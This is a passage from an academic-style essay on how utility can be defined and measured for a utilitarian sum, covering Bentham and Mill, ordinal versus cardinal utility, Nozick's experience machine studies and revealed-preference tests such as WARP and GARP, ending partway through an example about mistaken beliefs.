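# What utility is, and how to identify people's preferences for a utilitarian sum

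## What a utilitarian sum requires of a measure of utility

Utilitarianism is the moral view that one outcome is better than another when the total well-being of everyone affected is greater. Well-being means how well a person's life goes for that person. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill gave the view its classic form in Britain between the 1780s and the 1860s, and economists adopted much of their vocabulary, including "utility" for the quantity being summed.

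Economists write the sum as W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, where W is the value of an outcome, n is the number of people, and u₁ is the first person's utility in that outcome. The formula leaves open the hard questions of what each u measures and how anyone could find it out. The word "utility" is little help, because its meaning has changed several times.

### How the word changed its meaning

In plain English, utility means usefulness. John Broome (1991), in *Utility*, points out that Bentham narrowed it to one kind of usefulness. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham defined utility as "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure" and the like, or to prevent pain. Utility in this sense was a property of things and actions, such as a warm coat's tendency to give its wearer pleasure. Bentham also held that a community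 is a "fictitious body" whose interest is the sum of its members' interests.

Earlier moralists such as Francis Hutcheson had already defined good as pleasure. According to *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023), Bentham added the idea that pleasure is a quantity that can be measured and compared between people, which let him apply the doctrine to taxes and legislation. He gives a procedure for evaluating an act in the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. For each person the act affects, he values every pleasure and pain it produces by intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, and includes the later pleasures and pains that follow from the first ones. He then subtracts each person's total pain from their total pleasure and adds up the balances.

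Bentham did not expect anyone to go through all this before every judgment. He thought of it as a standard that real deliberation could approach more or less closely. But he offered no way to measure intensity. In his example, people value an estate in land by how long they will hold it, how certain they are of getting it and how soon. They never consider the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, since that depends on how each owner uses it. The price of the land therefore does not reflect intensity, which is what is most likely to differ between two owners.

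Bentham also came to dislike his own term, "utility". In a note of 1822, he complained that it does not suggest pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and does not bring to mind the number of people affected.

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure itself, together with freedom from pain. He said that every defender of utility from Epicurus to Bentham had meant the same, though Bentham's own definition puts utility in the object that causes the pleasure. Mill also used "Utility", with a capital letter, as a short name for the moral principle. He used preference to compare pleasures. Of two pleasures, the more desirable is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, and Mill thought there was no other way to settle even which of the two is more intense. He therefore treated preference as evidence about pleasure, and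 not yet as what "utility" means.

That last step came from economics. William Stanley Jevons, a founder of modern price theory, still worked with pleasure, and wrote in *The theory of political economy* that "we must undoubtedly accept what Bentham has laid down" about pleasure and pain as quantities. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi explains in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that since Vilfredo Pareto, and especially since John Hicks's work of 1939, economists have accounted for behaviour by people's preferences and have treated a utility function as a convenient mathematical way of writing those preferences down. He gives two reasons for the change. Economists could drop an outdated psychology of pleasure, and they could work from choices, which anyone can observe, rather than from happiness, which is open only to introspection.

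### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, all things considered. Economics textbooks often use a narrower definition, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when she had a choice between the two (Broome 1999, *Ethics out of Economics*). Broome says this definition needs some repair. A person who is indifferent between two options still picks one of them, and her pick does not show that she prefers it. Harsanyi adds that choices do not always indicate people's real preferences. It is safer to define a preference as the ranking and to treat a choice as evidence of it.

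Preferences are more useful than a list of wants because they are comparative. Broome imagines meeting a thirsty person who wants water, cola and beer. Someone who knew all her wants would not know which drink to give her. They would need to know how she ranks the drinks, for example beer above cola above water.

A utility function turns such an order into numbers, giving one outcome a higher number than another exactly when the person prefers the first. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function always exists if her preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two outcomes she either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means, for example, that if she prefers beer to cola and cola to water, she also prefers beer to water. The function can give each outcome the number of outcomes she ranks below it, so that beer gets 2, cola 1 and water 0. The numbers 100,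 1 and 0 would work just as well, because the function only has to preserve the order.

In this sense, a person with such preferences maximizes her utility by definition. Harsanyi remarks that economists could restate their whole theory without mentioning utility, though with some inconvenience.

Broome complains that economists use "utility" for two different things. In *Lessons from economics*, he observes that the u's in a utilitarian sum must stand for well-being, since that is what utilitarians add. In the theory of consumers and markets, u stands for a number that represents preferences, and the theory does not imply that this number tracks what is good for anyone. A writer who treats the two senses as the same assumes without argument that whatever a person prefers is better for her.

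As a counterexample, Broome says he used to brush his teeth thoroughly, believing that this protected them, until his dentist hinted that he was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, thorough brushing had higher utility as a representation of Broome's preferences but lower utility as a measure of his good. Broome thinks confusing these two meanings is most harmful with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a cardinal utility derived from a person's preferences among gambles.

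The slide also has practical consequences. Friedman observes in *Utility* that economists who recommend abolishing tariffs or price controls usually assume that maximizing utility in the economist's sense also maximizes it in the philosopher's. Friedman expects the two to be closely correlated, because people usually choose what makes them happy, but not identical. Economists seem entitled to assume that much. How close the correlation is, and where it fails, are factual questions that people tend to overlook when they use the same word for both concepts.

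Broome's remedy is to call a person's good "well-being" instead of "utility". "Utility" can then mean the number given to an outcome for one person, as long as whoever uses the number also says what it measures.

### What the sum needs

Whatever the numbers measure, a sum makes three demands on them:

- There must be a number for each person in each outcome.
- The gaps between one person's numbers must mean something.
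- The numbers must come in a unit common to all persons.

A ranking of outcomes meets only the first demand. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a bus route, and has two residents to consider. The first prefers the pool and scores it 2, against 1 for the bus route. The second prefers the bus route and scores it 3, against 1 for the pool. The bus route has the higher total, 4 to 3. If the second resident scored the bus route 1.5 instead of 3, her ranking would be the same, but the pool would win by 3 to 2.5.

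| Scores | Pool (A) | Bus route (B) | Higher sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | B |
| Second resident's B lowered to 1.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | A |
| First resident's scores tripled | 6 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | A |

The rankings alone give no reason to favour the first row over the second. They show only that one resident wants the pool and the other wants the bus route. Which option has the larger sum depends on whether the second resident gains more from the bus route than the first loses by it. In the first row she gains 2 and he loses 1, but in the second row she gains only 0.5.

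The standard terms for this difference are "ordinal" and "cardinal". Ordinal utility represents only the order of outcomes, so any change to the numbers that keeps the order, such as squaring a set of positive numbers, preserves all of its information. Cardinal utility also represents the relative size of the gaps between outcomes. Only changes of the form v = au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive, preserve this information. Such a change can move the zero and resize the unit, but a gap that was twice as large as another remains twice as large. For example, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, yet on both scales the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25.

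With only two outcomes, each resident has only one gap between scores and nothing to compare it with, so lowering the second resident's score for the bus route to 1.5 could just reflect a switch to larger units. A third outcome rules this out. Suppose she scores a new clinic, which the town cannot afford, at 5, and this score and her 1 for the pool stay fixed. A score of 3 puts the bus route halfway between the pool and the clinic for her, while 1.5 puts it an eighth of the way up. No change of zero and unit turns one set of scores into the other. The two sets therefore differ on how much she values the bus route relative to the pool and the clinic, and a utilitarian has to find out which is correct.

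Even cardinal utility for each person separately does not meet the third demand. The last row of the table triples both of the first resident's scores. Tripling is one of the allowed changes, so nothing has changed for him alone, but the pool now wins by 7 to 6. To rule this out, we must be able to say that a unit of his utility is as large as a unit of hers. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more, or is better off, than another. Economists have long disagreed about whether such judgements make sense. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Kenneth Arrow's 1951 statement that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning" with Harsanyi's 1955 argument that it is meaningful.

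The sum does not need a common zero when the same people exist in every outcome. Adding 10 to all of one resident's scores raises the totals for the pool and the bus route by 10 each, so the winner stays the same. The zero matters only when outcomes differ in who exists, because someone who exists in only one outcome contributes their whole score to the comparison rather than the difference between two scores.

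Economists could give up the gaps between utilities because predicting what a shopper buys at given prices requires only the order in which she ranks the baskets she can afford. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras really cardinalists* summarizes the usual history, in which Jevons and his contemporaries treated utility as cardinal and economists from Pareto to Hicks replaced it with ordinal utility. Ivan Moscati, a historian of economics, objects that the early writers understood measurement in an older sense, as finding a thing's ratio to a unit, the way we measure length in metres. Measurement in this sense requires more than cardinality does, and more than a utilitarian needs for a fixed group of people, though an ordinal ranking provides too little.

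Mill saw that the sum rests on an assumption of this kind. Replying to the charge that utilitarianism presupposes an equal right to happiness, he wrote that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable whoever feels them, and that if the principle presupposes anything it is only that "the truths of arithmetic are applicable to the valuation of happiness". This understates the assumption, because arithmetic applies only if happiness comes in amounts that can be equated across people. Mill's account of the higher pleasures is hard to reconcile with this, since he allowed that people who know two pleasures may refuse to give up one for any quantity of the other. Taken literally, this means that no ordinary number can represent the value of the higher pleasure, because enough units of the lower one would add up to more.

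Anyone who wants to carry out the sum therefore has several jobs to do, roughly in this order:

1. Choose what the number measures: how people feel, how far they get what they prefer, or how much they have of certain goods.
2. Find evidence of it in people's choices, in their answers to questions, or in their reports of how they feel.
3. Correct the preferences that rest on mistakes.
4. Decide which preferences count, including those about how other people's lives go.
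5. Decide what to do when a person's preferences change.
6. Put different people's numbers on one scale, and add them.

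## Choosing what to measure: feelings, satisfied preferences or a list of goods

To measure a person's well-being, we must first decide what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three groups, as Fumagalli (2025) does in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. On a mental state theory, a person is well off to the extent that she has certain experiences. The best known is hedonism, the view of Bentham and Mill, which counts only pleasure and pain. On a preference satisfaction theory, she is well off to the extent that she gets what she prefers. On an objective list theory, she is well off to the extent that she has certain goods, such as health, friendship and knowledge, which benefit her whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

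The word "satisfaction" can mislead here, because preference theorists do not require a feeling of satisfaction. Suppose a father wants his sick daughter, who lives abroad, to recover. Her recovery satisfies his preference even before he hears of it, though he will probably feel satisfied when the news comes.

The theories usually agree, because people tend to want and enjoy goods on the list, such as health and friends. To choose between the theories, philosophers look for cases where a person has good feelings, a satisfied preference or a good on the list without the other two.

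### The experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick invented the most famous case of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and revised it in *The Examined Life* (1989). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version. Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. A user could have the experience of writing a great poem, or of loving someone who loves her back, exactly as it feels from the inside. She forgets having entered, so knowing the truth cannot spoil her pleasure. Friendly, trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asks readers whether they would connect for the rest of their lives.

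Nozick expected most people to refuse. If only feelings mattered to how well a life goes, refusing would be a mistake, since the machine offers better feelings than real life does. The argument applies to any theory that says only states of mind matter, and for decades philosophers treated it as a decisive refutation. The philosopher Dan Weijers listed twenty-eight scholars who had written that it succeeds.

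Even if everyone refused, that would not prove that living in reality is good for them. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who does not value it need not be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. The argument is that so many people care about living in reality because it is good for them. The inference fails if something else explains the refusals better.

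### Harsanyi's arguments against happiness theory

Harsanyi argued against hedonism, which he called "happiness theory" and defined as the view that a person's utility is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. He said that people want to actually have money, success, love and respect, and would not settle for believing they have them, even if they could never tell the difference. He added that false beliefs are dangerous because they lead to bad decisions. A hedonist can accept the point about bad decisions, since they usually end in pain, so the disagreement is only about illusions that do no further harm.

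He also argues that many desires, which he calls autonomous desires, do not aim at pleasure. A sports fan enjoys her team's victory because she already wanted the team to win. People often eat simply because they are hungry, even when the hunger is not unpleasant and they have given little thought to enjoying the food. They look things up out of curiosity, whether or not they expect to enjoy the answer.

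He thinks that perhaps the most important objection concerns altruism. If people did everything for their own happiness, then parents who make great sacrifices for their children would really be acting for themselves, which he calls absurd. The parents may feel happy to help, but their own happiness is a secondary consideration.

Harsanyi's points about altruism and autonomous desires work well against psychological hedonism, the theory that people only ever pursue their own pleasure, which Jevons used to explain economic behaviour. But someone can reject psychological hedonism and still think that only pleasure makes a life go better for the person living it. Such a hedonist can say that the parents give up some of their own well-being for their children, which is what most people mean by a sacrifice. A simple preference theory has more trouble explaining the sacrifice, because parents who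 prefer to make it get what they prefer, and it is hard to say what they have lost. Harsanyi's remaining argument is the fool's paradise, which relies on the same reaction as Nozick's machine.

### Why people refuse the machine

Hedonists reply that people refuse to connect to the machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. Weijers put Nozick's 1974 question to 79 people, and 84% declined to connect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who declined had rejected some part of the set-up, for example because they worried that the machine might malfunction. Some said they had responsibilities to others, though Nozick had told them to set this aside. In the 1974 version users come out every two years, and 9% of the refusers objected that this would be depressing, which is a hedonistic reason. Among those who chose reality in a 2018 study by Löhr,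 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople failed to imagine the case as described.

Another reply appeals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) describes an experiment in which students who filled out a survey received a mug or a chocolate bar at random. They could swap one for the other at no cost, but only about 10% did. If people hold on to a mug because they already have it, they may hold on to their present lives for the same reason.

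Felipe De Brigard tested this idea by reversing the story. He told American students to imagine that they had spent their whole life so far inside a machine, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. He used three versions, with 24 students for each (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*). The first didn't describe the student's real life. In the second, the student was really a prisoner in a maximum security prison, and in the third, a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when it wasn't described, 13% when it was prison and 50% when it was Monaco. If people cared about reality as much as their answers to Nozick suggest, far more of them should have chosen the life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people are mostly reluctant to abandon the life they know. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he defends much the same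 view and adds risk aversion as another influence.

The 50% and 54% figures represent only twelve and thirteen of 24 students. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also objects that De Brigard reversed the status quo bias rather than removing it, so that it now favours the machine.

Weijers tried to remove it in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). In his scenario, a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and will not remember choosing. Weijers asked 82 people what would be best for Boris himself, and about 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original question.

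Status quo bias accounts for only part of that rise of about 40 percentage points. Weijers also tested intermediate versions, and attributes 16 points to removing other irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to making the status quo neutral.

Weijers also suspected that people were trying to keep their relationships, since De Brigard's students would have lost everyone they knew by unplugging. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, whether a place in a machine would be best for them, and 42% said yes. Another 101 people read the same story but were also told that their family and friends had all accepted places in machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. In this group, 68% said yes.

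This result is awkward for both sides. A person who turns down a more enjoyable life to stay in touch with real friends seems to value something besides feelings, since the machine would have supplied enhanced copies of those friends. That choice is hard to dismiss as bias. But when there are no friends to lose, reality seems to matter much less than Nozick thought. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that acceptance rose from 29% to 53% when they replaced the machine with a pill. The pill tests a different choice, because it changes how people feel but leaves them in the real world. Still, the result suggests that many people will accept artificial pleasure if it does not cut them off from the world.

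Rowland objects that Weijers's story about Boris cannot show that reality has no value, because life in the machine is far more enjoyable. Someone could think that reality is good for Boris but that the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

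Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist would say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia article, this severely undermines the study. That seems too harsh, because participants also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who saw no difference would also have chosen each life about equally often.

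In *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe a more serious worry, which they call the freebie problem. When two options are identical except that one includes an extra, people may choose that one even if they doubt the extra is worth anything. Someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true still has a reason to choose reality for Boris, since Boris loses nothing by it.

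Nozick's original question is therefore poor evidence, because the answers shift so much with details that should not matter. Rowland's result is harder to explain away, but it shows only what people choose when contact with reality requires no loss of pleasure. Counting both pleasure and contact with reality in a utilitarian sum would require knowing how much of one is worth how much of the other, which these experiments do not measure.

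### What speaks for preferences

According to preference theories, connecting most people to the machine would make them worse off, because they want to live in the real world. These theories also imply that the minority who want to connect would be better off inside, which people who share Nozick's reaction may find hard to accept.

The main attraction of the preference theory is that it uses each person's own standard of what is good for them. Harsanyi holds that our own needs, desires, preferences and interests ultimately decide what is good for us. He mentions Sigmund Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. Someone who measured only feelings would probably have to say that Freud chose badly for himself. A preference theorist can accept Freud's judgment, and also that of a patient who wants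 the painkillers. Pleasure still counts, but how much it counts depends on each person's preferences.

Harsanyi defends the same idea against the list theorists. The philosopher Tim Scanlon had argued that people desire friendship and knowledge because they understand that these things are good, and that being desired is not what makes them good. Harsanyi answers that friendship would have no value in itself for solitary creatures who could not enjoy each other's company, even if they saw the use of having helpers nearby. Scanlon admits that he does not explain what makes the things on the list valuable. Harsanyi thinks they are valuable because they are the objects of basic desires that nearly all human beings share.

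A list theorist could reply that the solitary creatures show only that what is good for a creature depends on its nature. A human recluse who no longer wants company may still be missing something. I doubt either side can prove its case with such examples.

Harsanyi points out that people have much the same basic desires but rank them very differently, for example when they divide their time between work and family. This matters for measurement because a sum needs weights, and a bare list of goods does not include them. Each person's preferences supply a set of weights for that person.

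### Satisfied preferences that benefit nobody

The main objection to measuring satisfied preferences is that people can get what they prefer and be no better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that few people defend the view that satisfying a preference always contributes to well-being. Hausman and McPherson (2009) give two reasons in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. Preferences can rest on false beliefs, as in Broome's tooth-brushing example, and people do not always prefer things for their own sake.

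Theorists usually deal with false beliefs by counting only informed preferences, the ones a person would have if she had all the relevant information and used it fully. Harsanyi and Fumagalli both defend theories of this kind. But information does not solve the other problem, that satisfying a preference may not benefit the person who has it. A mildly hungry woman who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger may know all the facts and get what she prefers, but she is still hungry. Someone else may hope that there is life on one of Saturn's moons. If there is, her hope has come true, but she may never find out, and her own life is unchanged.

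Fumagalli answers that many cases are not in dispute. People often know whether they have got what they wanted, and what they wanted often concerned their own lives. He adds that other theories face disputed cases too. This is a reasonable defence of preferences as a working guide, but it does not explain why satisfying some preferences benefits the person and satisfying others does not. A theory of what well-being consists in ought to explain that.

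### Preferences as evidence of well-being

Hausman and McPherson conclude that well-being is not the satisfaction of preferences. They still think economists may use preferences to measure it, just as a doctor may use a patient's temperature as evidence of an infection. On this view, economists need only a reliable connection between what people prefer and what is good for them, not a theory of what well-being is.

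Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions under which Daniel Hausman takes a person's choices to be good evidence:

- She has true beliefs about which alternatives are open to her.
- She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
- Her choice aims at her own well-being.

The woman with the sandwich fails the last condition, so her choice is not evidence that she is better off hungry. A smoker who knows she should quit but keeps smoking out of weakness of will also fails it. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, accepts the consequence that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of well-being.

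To apply the conditions, an economist has to know something about what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. But nobody needs to study choices in cases that platitudes cover. Hersch therefore suggests a more charitable reading, in which economists use the obvious cases to learn in what kinds of situation people choose well for themselves, and then trust people's choices in similar situations where the answer is not obvious. One of his examples is whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester.

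Critics doubt that this is enough. In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), Sarch argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence, or the best available. Fumagalli thinks this is hard to show without a theory of well-being. He also notes that Hausman has acknowledged that people often fail to meet all the conditions at once.

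Hersch objects that the same reasoning would justify other measures just as well. People are usually competent judges of how their lives are going, so surveys of life satisfaction are evidence too. These surveys sometimes go wrong, as in one experiment where people who had just found a dime on a copy machine reported being happier with their life as a whole. But choices sometimes go wrong too, and Hausman's account offers no way to decide between two measures that pass its test but disagree.

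Hersch gives the example of economic growth. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that income and happiness are correlated within a country, but much less clearly across countries or over time. Other economists dispute the finding. If it is right, a government that measures well-being by income per head will see growth as much more beneficial than one that measures well-being by reported satisfaction. Hersch thinks policymakers must then commit themselves to a theory of well-being, choose a measure on practical grounds, or give up trying to promote well-being.

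He seems right about the hard cases. The platitudes also amount to a short list of goods that includes enjoyment and health, so economists who use them to check preferences already rely on some view of what is good for people. That view works for everyday purchases because it is vague and almost everyone shares it, but it gives little help when a person has to trade one of these goods against another.

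### What the measurer has to collect

The resident in the earlier example prefers a new bus route to a swimming pool. Suppose she wants the bus so that she can visit her brother in a nursing home twice a week. She finds the visits draining, and she would have enjoyed the pool.

| What the town counts | What it has to collect | What it would probably find for her |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Her reports of how she feels through ordinary days, with the visits and with the pool | The pool is better |
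| Satisfied preferences | What she chooses, or what she says she would choose or pay | The bus is better |
| A list of goods | An agreed list with weights, and facts such as her health and the time she spends with family | It depends on the weights |
| Preferences as evidence | Her choice, plus what she knows, how well she judges and whose good she has in mind | It depends on why she goes |

To measure feelings, the town could use the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people go through the previous day's events and rate how they felt. To measure a list of goods, it could copy existing indices, which use facts such as life expectancy and literacy rates, though someone would still have to decide how much an hour with her brother counts compared with an hour of exercise.

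If the town treats her preference as evidence, it needs to know why she makes the trip. If she thinks her own life would be worse if she lost touch with her brother, her choice is a reason to think the bus is better for her. But if she goes only for his sake, the town learns little about her own well-being from her choice. To find out, the town would have to ask her, because ticket sales show only that she took the bus.

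## Reading preferences from choices

Economists infer people's preferences mainly from records of what they buy and which buses they take. A preference inferred this way is called a revealed preference. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938. At the time, economists explained what shoppers buy by their preferences, and Samuelson wanted to do without preferences because nobody can observe them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed to "start anew" and define preference in terms of choice.

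Economists now use Samuelson's method mostly to work out people's preferences, which he had hoped to eliminate, according to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024). In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added further conditions on choices and showed that the method then had the same implications for demand as the theory it was supposed to replace. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

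### From menus to a ranking

The observer first records what a person chooses from several menus. Suppose a café keeps a record for the thirsty customer who likes beer, cola and water:

| Menu | Her choice |
|---|---|
| Beer, cola, water | Beer |
| Beer, cola | Beer |
| Beer, water | Beer |
| Cola, water | Cola |

Economists write C(A) for whatever she chooses from menu A. C(A) can contain several options if she would be content with any of them.

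The simplest way to infer her preferences is to count X as at least as good as Y for her if she chooses X from some menu that also contains Y. She prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X, and she is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. The first row of the table therefore shows that beer is at least as good for her as cola and water. She never chooses cola or water when beer is available, so she prefers beer to both.

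The observer then checks that the choices fit together. The usual test is the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, or WARP. If she chooses X when Y is available, there must be no menu containing both from which she chooses Y and not X. In symbols, where ∈ means "is among":

If a person is willing to choose X from a menu that also contains Y, then whenever X is on a menu from which they are willing to choose Y, they are willing to choose X too.

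The customer would violate WARP if she took beer from the full menu but cola from the menu of beer and cola.

WARP combines two simpler conditions. The first is that removing options she did not choose should not change her choice. The second concerns ties. Suppose she would be equally happy with either of two restaurants within walking distance, and then gets the use of a car. She may now choose a restaurant further away, but if either nearby one is still among her choices, the other should be too.

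Choices from pairs alone can satisfy WARP without giving a ranking. Suppose she takes beer over cola, cola over water, and water over beer. Each pair appears only once, so no two choices conflict, but her preferences run in a circle. Any choice from a menu of all three would conflict with one of these. If she takes beer, for example, she has chosen it with water available, though she took water when the choice was only between those two. If her choices from every possible menu satisfy WARP, the preferences inferred from them are complete and transitive, so the observer can rank the drinks.

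In the table, beer comes first, cola second and water last. To learn how large the gaps between them are, the café would have to offer choices involving gambles, such as a choice between a guaranteed cola and a coin toss for beer or water.

### Budgets and the generalised axiom

Shoppers choose only from the baskets they can afford, and the set of affordable baskets changes with prices and income. Economists therefore see choices from only some of the possible menus, so they need a test that works on an incomplete record.

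Suppose a woman spends €12 a week on coffees and rolls. In the first week a coffee costs €1 and a roll €2, and she buys 2 coffees and 5 rolls. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 5 coffees and 2 rolls.

| | Cost of 2 coffees and 5 rolls | Cost of 5 coffees and 2 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (coffee €1, roll €2) | €12 (bought) | €9 |
| Week 2 (coffee €2, roll €1) | €9 | €12 (bought) |

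In week 1 she could have bought the second basket for €9 and spent the other €3 on three more coffees. If she always wants more, she must prefer the first basket to the second. But in week 2 she could have bought the first basket with three extra rolls, so she must also prefer the second basket to the first. No utility function can fit both choices, because it would have to give each basket a higher number than the other.

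The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules this out. If p₁ is the set of prices in week 1 and x₁ is the basket she bought that week, then the week 2 basket, x₂, would have cost p₁·x₂ at week 1 prices. Basket x₁ is "directly revealed preferred" to x₂ if p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂, meaning she could have afforded x₂ when she bought x₁. With more than two weeks, such links can form a chain from one basket to another. GARP requires that if a chain leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xᵢ must cost at least as much as xⱼ at the prices she faced when she bought xⱼ. Otherwise, she bought xⱼ when she could have had xᵢ for less, even though her other purchases imply that she likes xᵢ at least as much.

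Now suppose she had bought 3 coffees and 6 rolls in week 2, which also cost €12. She could have afforded the first basket that week, so the new basket ranks at least as high as the first. In week 1 the new basket would have cost €15, more than she had, so buying the first basket then does not show that she preferred it to the new one. These purchases therefore satisfy GARP.

Afriat's theorem states that whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function explains all of them. The reverse also holds for anyone who always wants more. In the example, one such function is the smaller of two numbers, the number of rolls and the number of coffees plus 3. It gives the first basket 5 and the new one 6, and a shopper who maximized it would have bought exactly these baskets. Many other functions fit the same two purchases, and they can rank baskets she has never bought differently.

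A single inconsistency is enough to fail GARP, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index that measures how badly a person fails. The economist supposes that the shopper had only a fraction e of her budget each time, so fewer baskets count as affordable alternatives. The index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains, so a fully consistent shopper scores 1. The woman who bought 2 coffees and 5 rolls and then 5 coffees and 2 rolls scores 0.75. With €9 instead of €12, the basket she passed over each week would have used up her whole budget, so her purchases could mean that she is indifferent between the two.

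### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave this test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue and a red account. The computer drew a new budget line at random each round, which set how many points participants gave up in one account for each point they added to the other. At the end, it picked one round and, with equal probability, one of the two accounts, and paid the participant €0.25 for each point in that account.

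The average efficiency score was 0.881, which means budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a participant's contradictions. Students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, had averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, although they faced 50 budgets, a stricter test. Among the Dutch participants, older people's budgets had to shrink by 5.1 percentage points more than younger people's. The gap was 3.3 points between low and high incomes, 2.6 between low and high education, and 2.4 between women and men.

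Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15–19% more wealth for each additional standard deviation in the score of the person managing their finances, after accounting for income, education and occupation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the scores reflect something about how people make decisions outside the experiment.

A score below 1 means that no utility function fits all of a person's choices. Choi and colleagues mention several possible reasons. The participant may have miscalculated, clicked in the wrong place or used a rough rule of thumb. The way a choice is presented can also affect it. Something that matters to the participant but that the experimenters did not record may also have changed between rounds. Only some of these are mistakes, and the score does not show which reason applies.

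A perfect consistency score doesn't guarantee good choices either. Someone who puts every point in the blue account is perfectly consistent, since she could be maximizing the number of blue points. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points cost more, choosing red would have given her the same chance of a larger prize. To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. A utilitarian who relied on consistency alone would therefore sometimes mistake a careless habit for a preference.

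### The last apple

Choices can also fail the test when nothing is wrong with the person who makes them. The best-known example comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the fruit basket because taking the last piece of fruit would be rude. If the basket had also contained an orange, she would have taken the apple. In Sen's own version, the other piece of fruit is a second apple.

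The guest violates WARP, because an orange that she does not take changes her choice between an apple and nothing. Under the rule for inferring preferences, taking the apple from the fuller basket implies that she finds the apple at least as good as taking nothing, and declining the last apple implies that she finds taking nothing at least as good as the apple. An observer who followed the rule would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care whether she gets an apple.

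Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. One of his examples is a man who accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain that the man learns something about the acquaintance from the menu. He likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and cocaine least. This ranking is the same in both cases, and the offer of cocaine changes only what he expects to happen if he goes to tea.

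Bossert and Suzumura also show how to repair the test for the polite guest. The observer lists the choices that a norm forbids, here taking the apple when it is the last piece of fruit. A chosen option then only has to be at least as good as the options the norm allows. When the basket holds a single apple, the norm allows the guest only to go without, so her choice reveals no preference. Her choice from the fuller basket shows that she prefers an apple to nothing.

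This works well if the observer already knows the norm. Otherwise, someone could explain any choices by supposing that a norm forbade everything the person did not choose. Bossert and Suzumura's method shows how to use outside information about norms, but someone still has to collect that information, which supports Sen's point.

### One choice, several explanations

Beliefs cause a more general problem. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Someone who saw only the spoon could explain it in several ways:

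| What Sam believes he is eating | What he wants | What he would do with a second spoonful, clearly labelled wasabi |
|---|---|---|
| Avocado | The taste of avocado | Leave it |
| Wasabi | The taste of wasabi | Eat it |
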